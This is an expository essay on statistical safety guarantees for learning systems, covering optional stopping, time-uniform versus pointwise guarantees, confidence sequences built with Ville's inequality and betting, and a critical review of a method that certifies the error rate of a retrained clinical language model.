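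The optimistic clinic could instead adopt the treatment as soon as the posterior probability of safety reaches 95%, which can happen at the earliest after 25 patients without an injury. If the treatment is just over the limit and the clinic never runs out of patients, the probability that it will eventually adopt the treatment is about 46%, compared with 11.8% when it checked only once, after 100 patients.

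The posterior is still correct if the prior is. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are unsafe, the clinic would eventually adopt all 900 safe ones and about 46 unsafe ones, so 4.9% of adopted treatments would be unsafe, in line with the 95%. If 900 of the 1,000 were unsafe, about 81% of the treatments adopted with the same procedure would be unsafe.

Jeffrey Rouder defended optional stopping in 2014 with simulations in which the true values came from the prior used in the analysis. In their reply, *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2021), Rianne de Heide and Peter Grünwald agree that optional stopping does no harm when the prior expresses what the researcher really believes. But most researchers use default priors, chosen for convenience, and with these the posterior could become misleading in variations on Rouder's simulations. Some default priors also depend on the design of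 the experiment, so it is unclear which prior applies when the design is not yet settled.

The two sides are largely talking about different averages. Rouder's result averages over treatments drawn from the prior, while the 46% applies to one unsafe treatment. A clinic that has promised to limit its failure probability for every possible harm rate can't rely on Rouder's average. It needs a time-uniform method, which limits the probability of at least one failure across all its looks at the data.

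### Harm that δ leaves out

Both schools assume a model of how the data arise. Neyman noted in a footnote that his long-run claim depends on the data following the assumed probability law. If the model is wrong, the true failure probability can be far from $\delta$.

The measure of harm may be wrong. Suppose the new treatment harms 8% of patients, but half of the injuries appear only after the clinic stops monitoring them. The recorded harm rate is then 4%, and the treatment has about a 9% chance of passing the 100-patient test instead of 0.2%. A bigger trial makes this worse, since a good test becomes almost certain to accept the treatment as the number of patients grows, because the recorded rate is below the limit.

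The patients' outcomes may also not be independent. Suppose the drug comes in 20 batches of five doses, one batch in 20 is contaminated on average, and a contaminated batch harms everyone who receives it. The harm rate is still 5%, but the trial now contains 20 independent observations instead of 100. The treatment passes if none of its batches is contaminated, and the probability of that is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, instead of 3.7%. The clinic could not detect the problem from the count of injuries, since a trial without contaminated batches has none.

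The harm rate can change after the clinic has made its choice. Suppose the new treatment harms 2% of patients under 60 and 12% of older ones. If 20% of patients are older, as in the trial, the harm rate is 4%. If the clinic later moves to a district where half of its patients are older, the rate rises to 7% without any change in the treatment or the policy.

Giguere developed Seldonian algorithms for this situation, which he calls demographic shift, where the shares of certain groups change but nothing changes within each group. The user states either the new shares or a range for each, and the policy has to pass the safety test for every mixture in that range. In our example, if the share of older patients could be from 10% to 40%, the test would have to use the worst case, a harm rate of 6%, and ideally reject the policy.

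He tested the algorithms on predictions about students, using five definitions of fairness between the sexes, and changed the racial mix of the students after training. The standard Seldonian algorithms then exceeded the limit on their failure rates. The new algorithms stayed within it, even when the change was chosen to do as much damage as possible, but they were less accurate and usually needed more data to return a solution. The clinic example illustrates why they need more data. Only 20 of its 100 trial patients are older, and even if none of them were harmed, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate for older patients would be 13.9%.

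Giguere also gives algorithms for more general changes, in which the groups may behave differently. These also returned safe solutions, but the solutions were less accurate and the algorithms needed more data. No algorithm can protect against every possible change, since a treatment that was harmless in the trial could harm everyone later. The user still has to specify how much conditions might change, and the guarantee no longer applies if they change more than that.

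## Why the guarantee must hold at all times together

So far the clinic has chosen a policy once and kept it. Suppose it now chooses again every month by testing the new treatment on a fresh group of patients. If the treatment passes, everyone gets it the following month. Otherwise, they get the default. Each decision has a failure probability of at most $\delta$ = 5%.

The promise that the policy is "safe with 95% probability" now has two possible meanings. Let $\pi_t$ be the policy in month $t$, and call a month safe if its policy is safe. A pointwise guarantee takes each month alone:

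$$\text{for every } t: \quad P\big(g(\pi_t) \le \tau\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

A time-uniform guarantee takes all months together:

$$P\big(g(\pi_t) \le \tau \text{ for every } t\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The two guarantees differ only in whether "for every $t$" stands outside or inside the probability. If it stands outside, then for any month named in advance, the policy is safe in at least 95% of possible histories, but these can be different histories for different months. If it stands inside, the policy is safe in every month in at least 95% of possible histories.

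Suppose the new treatment is unsafe and has a 5% chance of passing each monthly test. The tests are independent because they use different patients, so the probability of a year without an unsafe month is $0.95^{12}$, or 54%. The chance of at least one unsafe month is therefore 46% in a year and 95% in five years. Under the clinic's stricter rule (at most one injury among 100 patients), a treatment just over the limit passes 3.7% of the time, so these chances fall to 36% and 90%.

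These figures depend on how the failures are related. The probability of at least one unsafe month in a year would be 5% if the failures always occurred together, and 12 × 5% = 60% if no two ever occurred in the same year. A clinic that knows only the pointwise guarantee can't tell where in this range its own probability lies.

### What a pointwise guarantee allows

The expected number of unsafe months is the sum of each month's probability of being unsafe. A pointwise guarantee with a constant $\delta$ therefore allows an average of $\delta T$ unsafe months over $T$ months. With $\delta = 0.05$, that is three unsafe months in five years.

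Hou, Tan and Zhong (2023), in *Probably Anytime-Safe Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits*, object to a guarantee that applies to each round separately. In their problem, a learner chooses a set of items in each round, such as the advertisements that a social media influencer posts each day, and some sets are too risky. They point out that a constant $\delta$ permits about $\delta T$ unsafe rounds in a run of $T$ rounds, and that a naive algorithm can stay below this number by testing all the options first, including the unsafe ones, and then using only those that passed. The number of testing rounds doesn't depend on $T$, so it is less than $\delta T$ in a long enough run.

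Hou and colleagues admit that part of this reasoning is not completely rigorous. The naive algorithm makes its unsafe choices early, when the probability of a safe round may be far below 95%, so it meets the pointwise limit only on average over the rounds. But an even simpler algorithm meets it in every round. Each month, the clinic rolls a twenty-sided die and gives everyone the new treatment if it shows a 1, and the default otherwise. Every month is then safe with at least 95% probability, however dangerous the new treatment is, without using any data.

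Hou and colleagues instead require

$$P\big(S_t \in \mathcal{S} \text{ for all } t = 1, \dots, T\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $S_t$ is the learner's choice in round $t$ and $\mathcal{S}$ is the collection of safe choices. They call this the "probably anytime-safe" constraint. Their measure of risk is the variance of the rewards, but the constraint works the same way for harm rates. If the new treatment is unsafe, the die satisfies it for one month but not for two.

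In *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng and Ratliff (2020) define the same kind of guarantee for reinforcement learning. In their Mars rover example, the algorithm has a model of how actions move the rover but not of how hazardous each place is. An algorithm is "$\delta$-safe" if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy it uses at every time step meets all the cost limits. A policy's cost is the long-run average cost the rover would incur if it kept using that policy, which corresponds to the harm rate in our example.

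### The moments that matter depend on the data

If the data influence which month a regulator inspects, the policy may be safe in that month with less than 95% probability, even if it is safe with 95% probability in any month fixed in advance. In that case, a company can't defend a separate guarantee for each month by arguing that the regulator will look at only one.

1. The policy in each round depends on the results so far.
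2. The moments at which its safety matters also depend on the results so far.
3. A guarantee must therefore hold at stopping times, which are moments chosen by looking at the data up to that point.
4. A guarantee that holds at every stopping time is a time-uniform guarantee.

The first step describes how online learning works. The second concerns when people ask whether a policy is safe, which often depends on the data. A company releases a policy when it first passes a test, and an investigation starts after an unusual number of injuries. In *Stopping Rules for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences* (2025), training ends when a calculated bound on the remaining error falls below a tolerance. The monitoring system in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) can stop collecting data once its bound on the risk is tight enough.

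People also change their plans. *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2020) describes a laboratory that adds subjects one at a time. It may stop for reasons that nobody could have fully listed beforehand: money runs out, the effect looks large enough, or the laboratory decides to settle for a smaller effect.

The die example shows why a pointwise guarantee is not enough for the third step. If the new treatment is unsafe, any month fixed in advance has a 95% chance of being safe, but the first month the clinic uses the treatment is certain to be unsafe. A journalist who writes about the treatment when the clinic introduces it will pick that month.

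Ramdas and colleagues prove the fourth step as follows. Let $A_t$ be the event that the policy in round $t$ is unsafe, and let $\sigma$ be a stopping time. If the policy is unsafe at $\sigma$, it is unsafe in at least one round, so a time-uniform guarantee implies $P(A_\sigma) \le \delta$.

For the other direction, suppose that $P(A_\sigma) \le \delta$ holds for every stopping time. It then holds when $\sigma$ is the first round with an unsafe policy. (If there is no such round, we set $\sigma = \infty$ and count no failure.) With this choice, the policy is unsafe at $\sigma$ exactly when some round is unsafe, so

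$$P(A_1 \text{ or } A_2 \text{ or } \dots) = P(A_\sigma) \le \delta.$$

The clinic can stop in the first unsafe month even though it doesn't know which policies are unsafe. It can stop in the first month it uses the new treatment, which is also the first unsafe month if the treatment is unsafe. The guarantee has to cover this case because it must hold for every harm rate the treatment might have.

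The result also covers moments chosen with hindsight, such as the worst month of the past year. A regulator who reviews the records later can pick any month for any reason, and the probability that the policy used that month was unsafe is still at most $\delta$.

This equivalence does not hold for guarantees in expectation. Suppose a policy's harm rate starts at 1%. Every month it either doubles or drops to zero for good, with equal probability, until it reaches 64% and stays there. The expected harm rate is 1% at every stopping time, but the expected harm rate in the worst month is 4%.

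### Testing the same data again and again

Instead of starting over every month, the clinic could keep adding patients to one trial and repeat the analysis, but this would raise the chance of a false alarm. When two treatments are equally good and researchers repeatedly test for a difference at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 8% for two tests, 14% for five and 19% for ten (Pocock, 1978, *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*).

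Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* reproduces figures that Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 for tests after every pair of patients. The table compares these figures with those for tests on fresh data.

| Number of tests | Growing data, normal measurements | Growing data, which patient did better | Fresh data each time |
|---|---|---|---|
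| 10 | 19% | 5.5% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 11% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 17% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 23% | 99% |

The probabilities rise more slowly as data accumulate because successive tests share most of their observations, so their errors tend to coincide. They are lower still when researchers record only which patient in each pair did better, partly because the earliest tests can't reach significance at the 5% level. Even if the first five pairs all favour the same treatment, the probability of such a result by chance is 6.25%.

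But the risk keeps growing with more tests, reaching 53% after 1,000 tests and 100% if testing never ends, according to Pocock. The usual margin of error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of observations $n$ grows, but the largest errors of the average shrink slightly more slowly, by a theorem called the law of the iterated logarithm. So an error eventually exceeds the margin.

The same thing happens with the clinic's safety test. Suppose the clinic calculates an exact 95% upper bound after every patient and adopts the treatment as soon as the bound is at or below 5%. The treatment can first pass after 59 patients, if none were injured. The next three chances come after 93, 124 and 153 patients, with at most one, two and three injuries respectively. A treatment just over the limit has less than a 5% chance of passing each of these four tests, but a 10.6% chance of passing at least one.

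Researchers still overlook this problem. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, examined methods that estimate how likely a system is to reach a goal. These methods collect data, calculate confidence intervals, and collect more data if the result is not precise enough. Six of the seven earlier methods of this type used the full failure probability at every repetition, which invalidates their proofs of correctness. Kueffner and colleagues show that with standard intervals, including Hoeffding's, the probability that every interval in an endless series is correct can be zero.

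### One set of bounds for every round

A learner can run indefinitely without eventually choosing an unsafe policy, because the risk grows only if each round brings a new chance of error. Suppose the clinic tests the treatment once, on 100 patients, and follows the result for five years. An unsafe treatment then has one chance to pass instead of 60, and the probability of any unsafe month is 3.7% instead of 90%. The clinic that collects fresh data every month has far more information but does worse because it discards its earlier results.

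A learner can also keep updating without letting the risk add up. Suppose it calculates an upper confidence bound $U_t(\pi)$ on the harm rate of every policy $\pi$ in every round, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ all these bounds are correct together. In each round it uses only a policy whose bound is within the limit. Whenever all the bounds are correct,

$$g(\pi_t) \le U_t(\pi_t) \le \tau \quad \text{for every } t.$$

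An unsafe round is therefore possible only if some bound is wrong, as in the proof for the Seldonian safety test. The probability of that is at most $\delta$, however many rounds there are. The learner doesn't need separate test data, because the bounds cover every policy it might pick.

All the bounds must still be correct together, so Zheng and Ratliff divide the failure probability $\delta$ across time steps. At time $t$ they allow a probability of $6\delta/(\pi^2 t^2)$ that any bound is wrong (here $\pi$ is the number 3.14…). Since $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, these probabilities add up to at most $\delta$, however long the algorithm runs.

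The rover's estimate for an action in a given place rests on a random number $N$ of observations, so Zheng and Ratliff apply Hoeffding's inequality to each possible value of $N$ from 1 to $t$. With $S$ places, $A$ actions and $m$ kinds of cost, the margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(S A (m+1)\,\pi^2 t^3/(3\delta)\big)}{2N}}.$$

The factor $m+1$ counts the costs and the reward. Of the three factors of $t$, two come from dividing $\delta$ over time and one from the unknown $N$. They appear only inside the logarithm, so they widen the margin slowly as $t$ grows. For one place, two actions, one cost and $\delta$ = 5%, the margin at time 10,000 is 31% wider than at time 100 with the same number of observations. Collecting twice as many observations by then more than offsets this increase.

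This method still treats errors at different times as if they never overlapped. Confidence sequences, usually built with Ville's inequality, use the overlap and can have narrower margins.

### When a weaker guarantee is enough

If harm is reversible, as when a shop loses revenue through a bad website and can make it up later, the number of unsafe months may matter more than whether there were any. A time-uniform guarantee then has no clear advantage. The clinic that tests once has a 3.7% chance of 60 unsafe months, an average of 2.2, which is the same average as for the clinic that tests every month.

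The objection is weaker when an unsafe decision can hurt people. An injured patient may not recover, and the clinic can't reverse a decision it doesn't know is unsafe. Hou and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has to stay in its lane at every moment, not just on average.

In *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024) suggest that systems that can recover are better served by requiring a high probability of returning to a safe condition within a set time. A pointwise guarantee doesn't provide this. They also warn that risk can build up over time even when a system is safe with high probability at each moment, so they express safety over a period as the probability that the first exit from the safe region comes after the period ends.

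The clinic needs a guarantee that covers all its months of operation together, even though it won't operate forever, because the risk already reaches 46% within a year. A limited duration does make the guarantee easier to provide. If the clinic plans for exactly 60 months of fresh tests, it can allow a failure probability of 5%/60 in each. A treatment then passes if none of 139 patients is harmed, compared with 59 patients for a single test at 5%. If the clinic doesn't know when it will stop, it can use Zheng and Ratliff's division of $\delta$, which requires 69 patients in the first month and 228 in the sixtieth.

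The last and strongest objection is that if the clinic will make one decision on a date fixed in advance, a guarantee for that date is enough and needs less data. Using the formula from Ramdas and colleagues' example with normally distributed measurements, a 95% interval that is valid at all times is about 1.7 times as wide as an ordinary one after 100 observations and twice as wide after 10,000.

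A few planned inspections also require only a modest increase in the maximum sample size. Pocock shows that researchers who plan ten tests can keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% by using a significance level of about 1% for each. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a course text, describes a trial designed to detect a difference of half a standard deviation with 90% probability. The trial needs 168 patients with a single analysis. With ten analyses, it needs at most 220 and may end much earlier.

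However, the researchers have to keep to the plan. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson insisted that the protocol should state the number and timing of the analyses. Pocock's survey of 40 cancer trials from the 1970s suggests that few trials did so. The organizers of 34 trials had fixed the number of patients in advance, but 33 had analysed results while the trial was running, and 22 of the 38 who answered had no rule for stopping early. Practice has changed, but a company that can see its results every day may still be tempted to depart from the plan.

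*Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) partly helps a clinic that has planned one test and wants to decide sooner. It proves that any valid test with a fixed date can be converted to one that is valid at every stopping time before that date. The clinic calculates the probability, given the results so far, that a treatment just over the limit would pass the final test. This probability changes with every patient, but its expected value at any stopping time is still 3.7%. If the first 60 patients are all unharmed, the probability is 40%, which is the chance of at most one injury among the remaining 40. The clinic could then stop and use a single random draw to adopt the treatment with 40% probability, without raising its overall failure probability.

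Few clinics would want to choose a treatment by lottery. Without the lottery, the clinic can adopt a treatment early only when the final result is already certain, for example after 99 patients without an injury. The method also doesn't cover a clinic that reaches patient 100, dislikes the result and enrolls more patients.

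## The mathematics of guarantees that hold at all times

The simplest way to make all of a learner's confidence bounds correct together is the union bound. Zheng and Ratliff's schedule, which allows an error with probability $\delta_t = 6\delta/(\pi^2 t^2)$ at time $t$, keeps the total at $\delta$ but widens the margins. With $\delta_t$ in place of $\delta$, the one-sided margin from Hoeffding's inequality after $t$ observations becomes

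$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta_t)}{2t}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta) + 2\ln t + \ln(\pi^2/6)}{2t}}.$$

For $\delta$ = 5% and 1,000 observations, this is 0.093, compared with 0.039 for a bound that only has to hold at that one time. Nearly all of the increase comes from the term $2\ln t$, which is 13.8, while $\ln(1/\delta)$ is 3.0.

Other schedules also add up to $\delta$, but some are much worse. If the learner allowed $\delta/2$ at time 1, $\delta/4$ at time 2 and so on, $\ln(1/\delta_t)$ would grow in proportion to $t$, and the margin would never fall below 0.59, no matter how much data the learner collected.

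Even a good schedule is wasteful, because it doesn't account for how much the errors at neighbouring times overlap. Dividing $\delta$ among stretches of time, each twice as long as the one before, would be less wasteful. Ten such stretches cover the first 1,000 observations. This requires a bound on the error that holds over a whole stretch at once.

### Why the margin has to widen

No method can avoid the extra width entirely. An ordinary interval has a margin of $c/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ observations, where the constant $c$ depends on the confidence level. If we check this interval after 100 observations, then 10,000, then a million, and so on, 99% of the data are new at each later check. The error is therefore almost independent of the previous one, and the interval has roughly the same positive probability of missing the truth each time. If the checks continue forever, the interval will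 eventually miss.

The law of the iterated logarithm says how large the errors get. If single observations have standard deviation $s$, the error of the average comes arbitrarily close to

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\ln n}{n}}$$

again and again, and from some point on it never exceeds this by any fixed percentage. The term $\ln\ln n$ grows without limit, but extremely slowly. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, point out that $\ln\ln n$ is only about 5.2 when $n$ is $10^{80}$, the number of atoms in the universe. The double logarithm also fits the idea of stretches. The number of stretches up to time $n$ grows like $\ln n$, and dividing $\delta$ among them adds a term of about $\ln\ln n$ to the margin's numerator.

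### Fair bets and Ville's inequality

The tool for a whole stretch comes from gambling. Let $M_t$ be a gambler's wealth after $t$ rounds. She starts with $M_0 = 1$ and can't go into debt. If every bet is fair or unfavourable, then whatever has happened so far,

$$E[M_t \mid \text{the first } t-1 \text{ rounds}] \le M_{t-1}.$$

A process with this property is a supermartingale, and if the two sides are always equal, it is a martingale. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, states that for any $c > 1$

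$$P(M_t \ge c \text{ for some } t) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

To prove it, let the gambler stop betting at the first time $\sigma$ when her wealth is at least $c$. From then on her wealth stays the same, which is also a fair game, so her expected wealth at any time $n$ is still at most 1. If she has stopped by time $n$, she has at least $c$. Therefore

$$1 \ge E[M_{\min(\sigma, n)}] \ge c \, P(\sigma \le n),$$

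so $P(\sigma \le n) \le 1/c$ for every $n$, and letting $n$ grow gives the result.

Markov's inequality gives the same bound of $1/c$ for a single time fixed in advance. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) describes Ville's inequality as an extension of Markov's to an infinite time horizon. The bound stays the same under this extension because a gambler who can stop whenever she likes still can't expect to profit from a fair game.

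The inequality is close to exact. A gambler who stakes everything on a fair coin in each round has exactly a 1/16 chance of ever reaching a wealth of 16. Her chance of ever reaching 20 is 1/32, below the bound of 1/20, because her wealth jumps from 16 to 32. According to *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022), such overshoot is the main source of slack and is usually minor in practice.

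### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of confidence intervals, one for each time, that all contain the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$. The idea goes back at least to work by Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins in 1967. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas give a general recipe for building one. For every possible value $m$ of the unknown mean, a statistician plays a separate betting game that is fair or unfavourable if $m$ is the true mean. The interval at each time consists of all values of $m$ for which her wealth has not yet reached $1/\delta$. The sequence fails only if her wealth reaches $1/\delta$ in the game for the true mean, which by Ville's inequality has probability at most $\delta$. According to Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, this recipe can in principle match or improve on any other confidence sequence.

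Hoeffding's inequality provides one such game. For observations between 0 and 1, let

$$M_t = \exp\left(\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{t} (m - X_i) - \frac{\lambda^2 t}{8}\right)$$

for some fixed $\lambda > 0$. By Hoeffding's lemma, each new observation multiplies this by a factor with an expected value of at most 1 if $m$ is the true mean. Solving $M_t < 1/\delta$ for $m$ gives an upper confidence bound that exceeds the observed average by

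$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda t} + \frac{\lambda}{8}.$$

If we choose $\lambda = \sqrt{8\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, the margin at time $n$ is exactly the one from Hoeffding's inequality, but the bound holds at all times. At any other time $t$, the margin is wider than the one Hoeffding's inequality gives for $t$ samples. It is large when $t$ is small, and it never falls below $\lambda/8$.

Robbins' solution was to mix many values of $\lambda$. The gambler divides her starting money among several games, and because each is a supermartingale, her total wealth is one too. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, also develop a method they call stitching. It breaks time into stretches of increasing length, uses the best $\lambda$ for each stretch, and divides $\delta$ among them. For observations between 0 and 1, one version has the one-sided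 margin

$$0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2t) + 0.72\ln(5.2/\delta)}{t}}.$$

The table compares the margins, in percentage points, for $\delta$ = 5%.

| Observations | Valid at one fixed time | Union bound over all times | Single $\lambda$, tuned to 1,000 | Stitching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2 | 25.2 | 21.3 | 19.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 9.3 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 1.9 | 0.21 |

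At a million observations, the stitched margin is 1.7 times the margin for a fixed time, and the union bound's margin is 3.2 times as large as the fixed-time margin. Howard and colleagues recommend stitching only when a simple formula is essential, because mixtures avoid the approximations used in stitching. One of their mixture bounds is at most twice as wide as an ordinary interval over five orders of magnitude in time. The user must still choose which sample sizes matter most, because a bound that is tighter at some times has to be looser at others.

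### Testing the 5% limit by betting

All the margins in the table are wider than necessary when harms are rare, because they are based on Hoeffding's inequality. With the stitched bound, the clinic would need about 1,570 patients, none of them harmed, to show that the new treatment is within the 5% limit. It could show this with far fewer patients by betting on the injuries directly.

Let $X_t$ be 1 if patient $t$ comes to harm and 0 otherwise. The clinic starts with a wealth of 1 and after each patient multiplies it by

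$$1 - \lambda(X_t - 0.05).$$

If the treatment harms a share $p$ of patients, the expected factor is $1 - \lambda(p - 0.05)$, which is at most 1 when $p$ is 5% or more. The wealth is therefore a supermartingale for every unsafe treatment, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The clinic can check its wealth after every patient and adopt the treatment as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

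With $\lambda = 1$, each unharmed patient multiplies the wealth by 1.05, and 62 in a row are enough. A test at a fixed date requires 59, so being able to check at any time takes only three more patients if nobody is harmed. But an injury multiplies the wealth by 0.05, which takes about 61 more unharmed patients to offset. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the clinic needs 122 unharmed patients if there are no injuries, but only about 26 more to offset an injury.

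The largest bet that can't lead to debt is $\lambda = 1/0.95$, or about 1.053. With this bet, the test certifies after 59 unharmed patients, the same number as the fixed-date test, but the first injury reduces the wealth to zero, and no later evidence can restore it. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and advise against it.

The best bet depends on the true harm rate. Over many patients, the wealth grows at a rate given by the expected logarithm of the factor, and for a harm rate $p$ below 5% this is largest at

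$$\lambda = \frac{0.05 - p}{0.05 \times 0.95}.$$

For a treatment that harms 2% of patients, the best $\lambda$ is 0.63. Each unharmed patient then multiplies the wealth by 0.98/0.95, and each harmed patient multiplies it by 0.02/0.05. These factors are likelihood ratios, the probability of the result at a harm rate of 2% divided by its probability at 5%.

| $\lambda$ | Patients needed if none is harmed | Extra unharmed patients per injury | Average number needed at a 2% harm rate |
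|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 122 | 26 | about 265 |
| 0.63 | 97 | 29 | about 250 |
| 1 | 62 | 61 | 37% chance of never certifying |
| 1.053 | 59 | no recovery possible | 70% chance of never certifying |

The clinic doesn't know the harm rate in advance, but it can hedge. With half its money on $\lambda = 1$ and half on $\lambda = 0.5$, it needs 73 unharmed patients if there are no injuries and 130 if there is one, compared with 62 and 123 for $\lambda = 1$ alone. It can also change $\lambda$ as it learns, as long as each bet depends only on earlier patients. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas build their intervals from such adaptive bets, and the intervals automatically become narrower when the data vary little, as they do when harms are rare.

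The argument works as long as each patient's risk under an unsafe treatment, given everything that happened before, is at least 5%. Patients don't have to be independent, so the test still works when earlier results decide who gets the treatment or how the policy changes. But the wealth is evidence only about patients the clinic has already treated, so the certificate is out of date if the treatment later becomes more dangerous.

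### Certifying a language model that keeps learning

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) applies such bets to a model whose behaviour does change. In its example, a hospital runs its own language model to answer clinical questions and retrains it weekly on local data. An automatic verifier checks each answer, for instance against dosage rules. Under the hospital's contract, at most 5% of the answers it releases may fail this check, and the limit applies continuously. The system can withhold low-confidence answers.

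Khosravi and Huo sort earlier methods by the kind of guarantee they offer:

- A fixed-horizon guarantee holds with high probability after a single calibration on earlier data that resemble the later data.
- A long-run-average guarantee limits only the average over a long period.
- A marginal-time guarantee holds at each time taken alone, so it is pointwise.
- An anytime-pathwise guarantee holds at all times together, so it is time-uniform.

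They argue that the contract requires a guarantee that holds at all times. The limit must also apply to the answers the hospital releases, not to all rounds. They adapted an earlier time-uniform method that counts every round and tested it in a simulation with a 10% limit. The failure rate was 4.2% by the method's own measure, but 14.7% of the released answers failed.

Their method gives each answer a score that is low when the model is confident. In the experiments, the model answers each question several times, and the score depends on how often the answers agree. A threshold $q$ is a rule to release an answer if its score is at most $q$. The method runs a separate betting game, like the clinic's, for each of 15 thresholds. If the answer's score is at most $q$, the method multiplies the wealth for $q$ by $1 - \lambda(X - \tau)$, where $X$ is 1 if the answer failed the check and 0 otherwise,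 and $\tau$ is the limit. If the score is above $q$, the wealth stays the same. The verifier has to check withheld answers too, or the method could never learn that a more permissive threshold is safe.

The system certifies a threshold once its wealth is high enough, and always uses the most permissive certified threshold. If no threshold is certified, it releases nothing. Because the model may get worse, one version of the method starts over at fixed times and cancels all certificates. With $m$ thresholds, this version allows each one a failure probability of $6\delta/(\pi^2 m j^2)$ in period $j$, which sums to $\delta$ over all thresholds and periods. With $\delta$ = 10% and 15 thresholds, a certificate requires a wealth of about 247 in the first period and 24,700 in the tenth. Starting over typically loses between 100 and 400 rounds.

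The bets adapt to the results so far and never risk more than half the wealth, but they are very small when the limit is low. With a 5% limit and no failures, the formula gives $\lambda$ = 0.055, so reaching even a wealth of 20 would take almost 1,100 answers, compared with 122 at $\lambda = 0.5$. The method shortens the wait by starting its games on calibration data. Khosravi and Huo prove that the waiting time grows at the best possible rate as the safety margin shrinks, but they treat the limit as a constant, so their result doesn't rule out a long wait when the limit is low.

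### Assumptions and slack

The guarantee depends on three main assumptions. The model and its scores must be fixed before the result of each round is known, so retraining can only happen between rounds. Answers with higher scores must not be safer than those with lower scores. And a safe threshold must remain safe until the next restart, or get worse only by an amount the user has specified.

The last assumption is the most doubtful for a model that keeps learning, because retraining can make the model worse. In one live experiment, Khosravi and Huo retrained a mathematics model after every 100 problems. They estimate that the most permissive safe threshold dropped at three of the seven transitions. They consider the assumption approximately satisfied and point to the version with restarts.

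If conditions are stable, the main theorem states that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the following holds at all times $T$ together:

$$R_T \le \tau + c_1\sqrt{\frac{L}{N_T}} + c_2\frac{L}{N_T}, \qquad L = \ln(1/\delta) + \ln\ln(eN_T + e).$$

Here $N_T$ is the number of answers released so far (counted as 1 if there are none), and $R_T$ is the share of them that failed the check. One $\delta$ covers the possibility that an unsafe threshold is certified. The other covers the possibility that unusually many released answers fail by chance, which a second supermartingale controls with the same kind of stitching as before.

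The two terms after $\tau$ are slack, and they shrink as the system releases more answers. Some slack is unavoidable, because a policy with a failure rate of exactly 5% will often have a run in which more than 5% of answers fail. The theorem leaves $c_1$ and $c_2$ unspecified, but with the constants from Howard and colleagues' stitched bound and $\delta$ = 10%, the slack would be about 8 percentage points after 500 released answers and 2 points after 10,000. The hospital could then be sure only of staying below about 13% after 500 answers and 7% after 10,000, not below the 5% in its contract. Khosravi and Huo write that their kind of guarantee holds "on every realized stream", but with the $\delta$ of 10% in their main experiments, the theorem guarantees a probability of only 80%.

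### How the method performed

The largest experiment used eight sets of medical, legal, financial, scientific and mathematical questions, six limits on the share of failures among released answers, from 5% to 30%, and ten random orders for each combination of question set and limit, or 480 streams. The share of failures never exceeded the limit in any stream. On one set of medical exam questions, the model failed 31.5% of the time. With a limit of 20%, the method released 39% of the answers, of which 11.4% failed. A competing method with a marginal-time guarantee exceeded the limit in 142 of the 480 streams. Another competing method, conformal risk control, never exceeded the limit but released nothing in 26 of the 48 combinations of question set and limit.

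These results are weaker evidence than 480 successes would suggest. The streams all come from eight fixed sets of questions, which the researchers replayed 30 times in shuffled order. In 15 of the 48 combinations, the new method released nothing, so it could not have failed. The count of violations also starts only after 500 released answers, which is hard to reconcile with the hospital example, where an early cluster of failures already breaches the contract.

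In a second experiment, Khosravi and Huo arranged the questions in 16 deliberately difficult orders, for example with easy questions first and hard ones later, and ran each order ten times. The new method had no violations in these 160 streams, while Learn Then Test had 40. But the new method released nothing in 9 of the 16 orders, which contradicts the paper's summary that it avoids refusing everywhere. Refusing can be the right response when no threshold is safe, but only the other seven orders tested whether the method can release answers safely.

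The live experiments are closest to the intended use. Four language models answered 10,300 questions in total across five pairings of a model with a question set, and Khosravi and Huo retrained the models between batches. They extended each recorded stream by replaying it in shuffled order, 20 times per pairing. At the main limits, they counted no violations in the 100 replays, and the method released at least half of the answers. However, shuffling a whole stream mixes answers from earlier and later versions of the model, which removes much of the change over time that the experiment was meant to test.

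Whether the mathematics model exceeded its limit also depends on the size of the slack. At most 40% of released answers were allowed to fail, and 32% had failed by the end. But in at least one replay the share reached 57.7% after the first 500 releases. The paper doesn't count this as a violation because it allows for the slack in the theorem. With Howard and colleagues' constants, the slack at that point would have been at most 8 points, so the peak would have counted as a violation.

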